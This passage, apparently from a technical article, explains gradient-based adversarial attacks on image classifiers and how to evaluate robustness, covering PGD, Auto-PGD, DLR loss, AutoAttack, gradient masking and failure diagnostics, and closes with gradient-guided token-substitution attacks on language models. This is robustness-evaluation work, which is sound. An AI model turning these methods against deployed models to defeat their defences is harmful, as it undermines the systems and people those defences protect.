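The true label's loss therefore rises only if the target gains more on the true class than the target's loss falls. In the example, the target's loss falls by 0.89, but the target gains only 0.5 on the true class, so the true label's loss falls by 0.39. With two classes, the two losses can't both fall, because any probability the target gains must come from the true class.

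*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows how the effect of a targeted step depends on the network's confidence. If the network is very confident in some other class, the gradient of the target's loss is approximately that class's logit gradient minus the target's, so a step against it raises the target's logit relative to the leading class's. When no class dominates, the gradient is a sum of such differences, one for each rival of the target, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. In the paper's example, the true class and the third class both have a probability of 0.47, so lowering the third class's logit reduces the target's loss as much as lowering the true class's.

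High confidence in the true class reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the logits of the true class, the target and a third class go from 5, 0 and 2 to 5, 1 and 1. The true class starts with a probability of 95%, and the target's logit rises by one unit relative to the true class's. The target's loss falls from 5.05 to 4.04. The true label's loss also falls, from 0.055 to 0.036, because the third class starts with much more probability than the target, so lowering its logit by one unit has a larger effect than raising the target's by one.

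A targeted attack can still work if it goes far enough. Once the target's loss drops below log 2, the network must classify the image as the target. But an attacker who stops after one targeted step without reaching the target class may leave the image easier to classify than before.

In attacks on programs, the attacker can't take a small step. Yefet and colleagues represent a variable's name as a vector with a 1 in the position for that name and 0 everywhere else. They take a gradient step, find the largest entry of the resulting vector, and change the variable's name to the one for that position. However short the gradient step was, the new name completely replaces the old one, so the slope at the old name may predict the loss at the new one poorly.

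They therefore check the network's answer after each renaming and keep searching if the attack failed. They also point out that there may be no renaming that produces the chosen label. In their tests, the attack produced the chosen label up to 89% of the time. A version that follows the gradient of the true label's loss and accepts any wrong answer succeeded up to 94% of the time.

The sign is easy to get wrong when an attacker switches between losses and logits. Ozbulak and colleagues print one general update rule for their experiments, which adds a positive multiple of the gradient. That is correct for the target's logit, which the attacker wants to raise, but adding the gradient of the target's cross-entropy loss would push the image away from the target. This is probably a slip in the printed formula, because their attacks did reach the target and they give the rule with a minus sign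 elsewhere in the paper.

### Lowering the true class's score

An attacker can also ignore the softmax and step against the gradient of the true class's logit. If the network has one output whose sign gives the class, as in the theorems on random networks, lowering the true class's score also raises the other class's score. If each class has its own logit, whether the loss rises also depends on how the step changes the other logits.

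Suppose the true class has a logit of 4 and its rivals have logits of 3 and 1. A step intended to lower the true class's logit changes the three to 3, 1 and 0. The true class's lead over its nearest rival grows from 1 to 2, so the loss falls from 0.35 to 0.17. If all three logits had fallen by the same amount, the probabilities and the loss would not have changed.

For a very short step, the change in the true label's loss is

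(1 − p) × (average change in the rivals' logits − change in the true class's logit)

where p is the probability of the true class, and the average weights each rival by its probability. The loss rises only if the true class's logit falls faster than this average. A distant rival with a negligible probability hardly matters, while a close one can decide the outcome.

Rival logits may often fall together, because the network computes them all from the same internal features. The logits for two dog breeds, for example, may both depend on features that detect fur and ears. A perturbation that suppresses those features lowers both logits, and may lower the wrong breed's logit more.

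Raising only the target's logit has a similar weakness, because the true class's logit may rise as well. Ozbulak and colleagues compared this approach with lowering the target's cross-entropy loss, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. They scaled each step so that the absolute changes to the pixels added up to the same total. Raising the logit took an average of 80 steps to change the network's answer, while lowering the cross-entropy loss took 55. They attribute the difference to the cross-entropy gradient also pushing down the leading class at the start of the attack. The choice between these losses matters more when an attack is used to measure robustness.

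### Gradients altered for ascent

Negating a gradient normally gives the direction in which the function falls fastest, because the gradient of −L is −1 times the gradient of L. Some attacks alter the gradient in ways that break this rule.

One is ADV-ReLU, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It changes how backpropagation passes through ReLUs but leaves the network's output as it was. Ordinarily, a ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its input is positive and blocks it if its input is zero or negative. This is correct for an infinitely small step, but a real attack step may switch the unit on or off. Liu, Zhou and colleagues identify two cases in which this misleads an attacker who wants to raise the loss:

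- In "wrong blocking", a unit is just below zero, and the loss would rise if the unit's output rose. A small push would switch the unit on, but the gradient through it is zero.
- In "over transmission", a unit is just above zero, and the loss would rise if the unit's output fell. The gradient promises a continuing gain, but the gain stops as soon as the unit reaches zero.

ADV-ReLU finds the units in each situation and ranks them using both the size of the gradient reaching each unit and the distance of its input from zero. For about the top 1% of these units, it passes the gradient in the first situation and blocks it in the second.

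Both corrections depend on whether the loss rises or falls with the unit's output. If the attacker wants to lower the loss, that relation reverses and different units need correcting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that negating their modified gradient does not give a more accurate direction for lowering the loss.

A case with two ReLUs shows what goes wrong. Let u and v be their inputs, which the attacker can change directly, and let the loss be

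5 + 2·max(0, u) − 3·max(0, v)

At u = −0.1 and v = 0.1, the loss is 4.7. The first unit is an example of wrong blocking and the second of over transmission. We assume that ADV-ReLU corrects both. The table shows sign steps of length 1, which leave an input unchanged if its gradient is zero.

| Goal | Gradient used | Direction (u, v) | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss | Ordinary | (0, −3) | 5.0 |
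| Raise the loss | Modified | (2, 0) | 6.5 |
| Lower the loss | Ordinary, negated | (0, 3) | 1.7 |
| Lower the loss | Modified, negated | (−2, 0) | 4.7 |
| Lower the loss | Modified, computed for the negated loss | (0, 3) | 1.7 |

The modified gradient is much better than the ordinary one for raising the loss, but its negative is useless for lowering it. A step along that negative pushes down a unit that is already off, and it does not raise the output of the second unit, which could keep rising and lower the loss without limit. The negative of the ordinary gradient has neither problem.

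If the attacker negates the loss before backpropagation, ADV-ReLU recomputes which units to correct. Neither unit now qualifies, because switching the first on would raise the loss and the second has no upper limit. The result is the correct direction, (0, 3).

Experiments support using ADV-ReLU's modified gradient to raise the loss, though the benefit varies a lot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues searched for the smallest successful FGSM step on 1,000 ImageNet images. ADV-ReLU shortened the average perturbation by 18.7% on NASNet-Mobile and 16.3% on Inception v3, but by only 1.8% on a VGG-16 and 0.3% on an adversarially trained Inception v3. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, it made the perturbations slightly longer on two of the five networks, so the correction doesn't always improve the ascent direction.

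The warning about negation rests on the algebra alone, because Liu, Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by turning every minimisation into a maximisation of the negated loss. In a targeted attack that uses ADV-ReLU, the attacker likewise has to negate the target's loss before computing the modified gradient.

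## What this means for designing attacks

Researchers measure a network's robustness by attacking it on a set of test images and reporting robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a badly designed attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

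How to fix a failing attack depends on why it fails. Shorter steps help if the loss is curved, but not if the gradient has rounded to zero or the attacker has picked the wrong target class.

### Many short steps

In the quadratic model, a single step of length ε has a linearisation error of bε²/2. Suppose the attacker instead takes k steps of length ε/k in the same direction and computes a new slope before each one. The k errors then add up to

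k × b(ε/k)²/2 = bε²/(2k)

so ten steps cut the error to a tenth. The loss doesn't have to be smooth for this to work. In a ReLU network the slope changes in jumps, and each jump spoils the prediction only for the step in which it occurs. If the changes in slope along the path add up to V, ignoring their signs, the total error is at most Vε/k.

Short steps help an attacker because each new gradient can point in a different direction. The smaller errors don't raise the loss by themselves, since k short steps in one direction end at the same point as one long step. In the earlier example with a = 2 and b = −100, a single step of 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.025. With steps of 0.01, the loss is up by 0.015 after the first step and by a total of 0.020 after the second, where the slope is zero and the attacker stops.

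The step size still matters. With steps of 0.015, the same attacker moves from 0.015 to 0.03, where the slope is negative, then returns to 0.015 and repeats the cycle. Its best gain is 0.0188, however many steps it takes. Croce and Hein saw something similar when they ran PGD with a fixed step size on real networks. The loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those gave no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

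### Random starts

Many versions of PGD start at a random point inside the allowed box so that the first gradient isn't computed at the clean image, where Tramèr and colleagues found it can be misleading. Repeating the attack from several random points also lets it reach different peaks of the loss. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) gives the purpose as avoiding poor local optima. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts help especially against robustly trained models.

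Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, with perturbations almost at right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

Some adversarial perturbations have a negative dot product with the gradient at the clean image. For these, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will fall, but it rises. FGSM cannot produce such a perturbation, because its step always has a non-negative dot product with that gradient.

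Restarts take a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues tested their LLR network with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of the same robust accuracy with at most 1,900 gradients per image.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, adjusts the step size as it goes. The user sets only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box, and the attack considers halving it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

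- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After each halving of the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the long early steps. For a budget of 8 levels out of 255, the step size starts at 16 levels and can shrink to a sixteenth of a level.

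Under the 75% rule, the attack in effect keeps a running count of the ascent steps that fail to raise the loss. If more than a quarter of the steps fail, the current step is probably too long for the linear approximation, and the attack shortens it.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where the longest fixed step, 2ε, worked best. Shortening the step is the wrong response for these models because the gradient is misleading even over short distances.

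### Vanishing gradients and margin losses

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The true class's gradient has weight −(1 − p), where p is the true class's probability, and each wrong class's gradient is weighted by that class's probability. When the network is very confident in the true class, all these weights are close to zero.

A small gradient causes trouble for FGSM only through rounding, since FGSM uses just the sign of each gradient component. The table shows the weights for two classes calculated in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

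| True class's lead | Exact probability of the wrong class | Computed weight, true class | Computed weight, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a lead of 18, the true class's probability rounds to 1. The computed gradient still points towards the wrong class but no longer away from the true one, so the sign step may move some pixels in the wrong direction. At a lead of 110, the computed gradient is zero.

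A network can have leads this large without being any more robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of its answers but turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 200. Croce and Hein made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate for one such network, the one described earlier with a vanishing gradient, just by dividing its logits by factors of up to 1,000. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes work by Yu and colleagues that also traces some overestimates of robustness to floating-point errors, and proposes a loss designed to reduce them.

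A margin loss avoids the problem by leaving out the softmax. Carlini and Wagner's version is

largest wrong logit − true class's logit

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its weights on the two logits are always +1 and −1, so its gradient doesn't shrink just because the correct class has a large lead. Where the logits are affine, the loss is convex because it is the maximum of several affine functions, so a gradient ascent step that stays on one affine piece can't lower it.

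This margin loss still grows when someone multiplies the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore divide by another difference between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

−(true class's logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The DLR loss is −2/4, or −0.5, for logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first, and it is the same for logits of 500, 300 and 100. The division makes the loss non-convex. For example, suppose the logits start at 0, −1, −2 and −3, with the true class still first, and a step moves the last two at constant rates to −2.2 and −1. The loss rises at first but ends at −1, below its starting value of −0.5.

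The table shows the average robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured on the 43 models. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by 4 to 6 points, while changing the step-size rule lowered it by 1 to 2. On individual models, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

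### Choosing the target class

Attacking the class with the second-highest logit seems natural, but it may not be the easiest class to reach. If the logits are linear, the Euclidean distance to the boundary with class k is

(true class's lead over k) / (length of the difference between the two logits' gradients)

Suppose the true class leads class A by 1 and class B by 3, and the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 1 and 6. The boundary with B is closer, at 0.5 units away compared with 1 for A, because the true class's lead over B shrinks six times as fast.

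*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on this estimate. It uses the linear approximation to estimate the distance to the boundary with each other class, steps to the nearest one, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the network's answer changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. When the limit is on the change to each pixel, it divides the lead by the sum of the absolute gradient differences to get the step size, and moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient difference. Because DeepFool recalculates after every step, it assumes linearity only for one step at a time, but its greedy choice of boundary may miss the smallest perturbation.

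On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison overstates the benefit of repeated linearisation. It measures Euclidean length, which FGSM doesn't try to minimise. It also uses the same ε for every image, large enough for FGSM to fool the network on 90% of them, so many images received a larger perturbation than they needed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image, however large ε was.

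MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) calculates the ranking only once, at the clean image. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, ranks them by the distance formula, and runs Auto-PGD towards the nearest nine. AutoAttack instead targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. In two of the paper's examples, MALT succeeded with classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, which AutoAttack never tried.

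MALT works only if the ranking at the clean image still holds further away. To check this, Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes along a path, as a fraction of the gradient's original length. They used two robust networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 and one on ImageNet with 4/255. The change was very small in random directions and larger in the gradient direction. The average change in the gradient direction was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many input values.

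They take this as a sign that networks are nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale, where adversarial examples usually lie. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the ImageNet budget was half as large per pixel, so the gradient changed as much over a step that was shorter relative to the image. Both networks were also robustly trained, which tends to reduce curvature. In separate plots, a linear approximation matched the logits well along the path to most adversarial examples, but less well for an image on which AutoAttack had failed.

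Nine robust models were between 0 and 0.07 percentage points less accurate under MALT than under AutoAttack. On each model, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on at most 7 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images or 3 more of the 5,000 ImageNet images.

The difference in running time is much larger. Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 forward and backward passes per image for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack, and they measured speed-ups of about 5 times on ImageNet and 3.5 times on CIFAR-100. MALT is faster because it omits three of AutoAttack's four attacks, including the one that doesn't use gradients. Its better ranking doesn't save the time, since AutoAttack's own targeted Auto-PGD needs 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT. Omitting the other three attacks loses nothing on models with well-behaved gradients, but it removes a safeguard on other models.

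### Checks that don't rely on the network's gradient

If a network masks its gradients, better steps and better losses may not help. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It normally does worse than a gradient-based attack. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it left 53.10% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD left 44.28%. If Square Attack does better than a gradient-based attack, the network's gradients are probably misleading.

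Croce and Hein found a clear example in k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 network with a very jagged loss. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered this to 39.99% and 32.34%, while FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. It was also the strongest of the four attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied for strongest on the ninth, so gradient-based results on MNIST need particular care.

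RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack, which uses random search, beats the gradient-based attacks. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that an evaluation is sound, because random search needs many queries and can miss adversarial examples too.

A transfer attack uses the gradients of a different network, the surrogate. If it succeeds where an attack on the network's own gradients fails, the network is masking its gradients. But a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a ResNet-18 surrogate to build adversarial examples from ImageNet images. Its attack fooled the ResNet-18 every time, a DenseNet-121 97.8% of the time, and a vision transformer, ViT-B, only 43.5% of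 the time. An earlier attack from the same surrogate fooled ViT-B 20.6% of the time. Judged by transfer alone, the same ViT-B would look much more robust under the earlier attack.

### AutoAttack in current practice

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss with nine target classes, FAB with nine target classes, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The first three take 100 iterations per run.

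Combining attacks helps because they fail on different images and different models. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%. On another, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to only 89.48% with cross-entropy, but to 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. The targeted DLR version was the most dependable of the four, always less than 12 percentage points behind the best attack.

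AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and recent work shows why passing it isn't enough. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites findings that TRADES, a well-established adversarial training method, masks gradients under some settings. It also cites flawed tests of defences that clean up images with a diffusion model, where incorrect gradients made the defences look stronger than they were.

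*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites an earlier warning by Carlini and colleagues that evaluators who test at one fixed ε can mistake a failed attack for robustness, and that they should use several budgets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, reports AutoAttack results at several budgets on 1,024 images.

Other researchers scale back their attacks to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 2,500 CIFAR test images (a quarter of the set), 40 iterations instead of 100, and no FAB, and concedes that the attack misses some borderline images as a result. With 2,500 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1 percentage point.

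The choice of software library also matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises tests of 102 attacks on nine networks. Auto-PGD was among the four that consistently did best, but results for the same attack varied significantly between libraries.

### Six ways an attack can fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the search for such mistakes into a set of automatic tests.

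| Failure | How the test detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component's derivative with that of the identity function |
| Noisy gradients | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes to the input |
| Wrong point returned | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point found |
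| Attack stopped too early | The last 10 steps still improve the best loss by at least 1% of its total change | Take more steps or change their size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The example fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the loss |
| Attack stuck in a flat or misleading region | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

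The third failure is a simple programming error, but it affected the standard PGD code in four widely used libraries. It matters most when the loss rises and then falls, because the last step can undo an earlier success. The sixth test works because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace it with one from another class, so an adversarial example must exist.

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defences, using 100 images for each. They fixed the failures the tests detected and ran the attacks again. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attacks, the repaired attacks and Auto-PGD without repairs.

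| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
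| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original attack on the diverse ensemble used only 10 steps of PGD, and 100 steps reduced the ensemble's accuracy to zero. Defensive distillation saturated the softmax. Using the logits directly fixed this problem, and the DLR loss worked without any fix. For the JPEG defence, the original attack and both Auto-PGD attacks targeted the undefended network and relied on the adversarial examples transferring to the defended one.

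DLR failed badly on two of the seven defences. One of them rejects unusual inputs, and its network gave nearly equal scores to every class, which made the denominator of the loss extremely small. No single loss is reliable on every model. On k-winners-take-all, even the better version of Auto-PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 19 points.

The tests found no problems in the control attacks, which were on an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. Pintor and colleagues then tested Auto-PGD on six more recent robust models, and the unlimited attack failed on 2 to 10 of the 10 images they tried per model. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which goes further than the evidence, because an attack that gets stuck far from an image can still find the adversarial examples within 8/255 of it. They don't report lower accuracies for these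 six models from a repaired attack.

### A short diagnostic

An evaluator can distinguish most of these problems with a few measurements. The first is to compute the loss gradient g at the clean image x, set s = sign(g), and record the loss and the true class's lead at x + ts and x − ts for step sizes t of ε/8, ε/4, ε/2 and ε. This takes one gradient and eight more runs of the network per image.

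Let F be the change in loss after the ascent step and B the change after the opposite step. In the quadratic model,

F + B = bt² and F − B = 2at

The two measurements give the slope a and the curvature b. If b is negative, the loss should peak at a step of a/|b|, and an attacker with a larger budget than that needs shorter steps.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| F is close to t‖g‖₁ and B is close to −t‖g‖₁ | The loss is nearly linear along s | Confirm with a multi-step attack |
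| F rises and then falls as t grows | The loss curves downwards | More and shorter steps |
| F and B are both positive at larger t | The loss bends upwards, or a second wrong class gains | Several target classes |
| The loss hardly changes but the lead does | Softmax saturation | A margin loss |
| F doesn't approach t‖g‖₁ even at very small t | A faulty or random gradient | Check the code, average the gradients |
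| Neither the loss nor the lead changes | A flat region or masked gradients | Random starts, a gradient-free attack |

These measurements cover only one line through the box of allowed changes, and the loss may bend elsewhere. The second part of the diagnostic is therefore to run FGSM and a multi-step attack with the same budget on the same images. If the multi-step attack does far more damage, as happened with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18, the linear approximation fails over the full step. If FGSM fools the network on many images where the multi-step attack fails, the multi-step attack has a fault, such as taking too few steps or returning the wrong point.

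Similar results from both attacks are reassuring only if the gradient isn't masked, since masking can make both fail. A gradient-free attack helps check for masking. Robust accuracy should also never rise as ε grows, because a larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one. If it does rise, the attack at the larger ε is missing adversarial examples that it found at the smaller one.

### Text

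An attack on text cannot take small steps. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, so even the smallest substitution replaces a whole vector e with another vector e′. The first-order estimate of the resulting change in loss is g·(e′ − e), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position.

If the two vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, the substitution moves the input at that position by 1.4 times the vector's length. An FGSM step of 8/255 moves a photograph by only about 6% of the length of its pixel vector. The estimate for text therefore applies a slope measured at one point across a distance over which the network may be highly nonlinear.

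One gradient still estimates the effect of every possible substitution, so using it to choose candidates takes little computation. The evaluator then has to run the model on the changed text to find the true loss. Doing this for a random sample of substitutions and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss also shows how good the estimates are. If that correlation is near zero, choosing substitutions by gradient is no better than choosing at random, and the failure of a gradient-based attack is no evidence that the model is robust.
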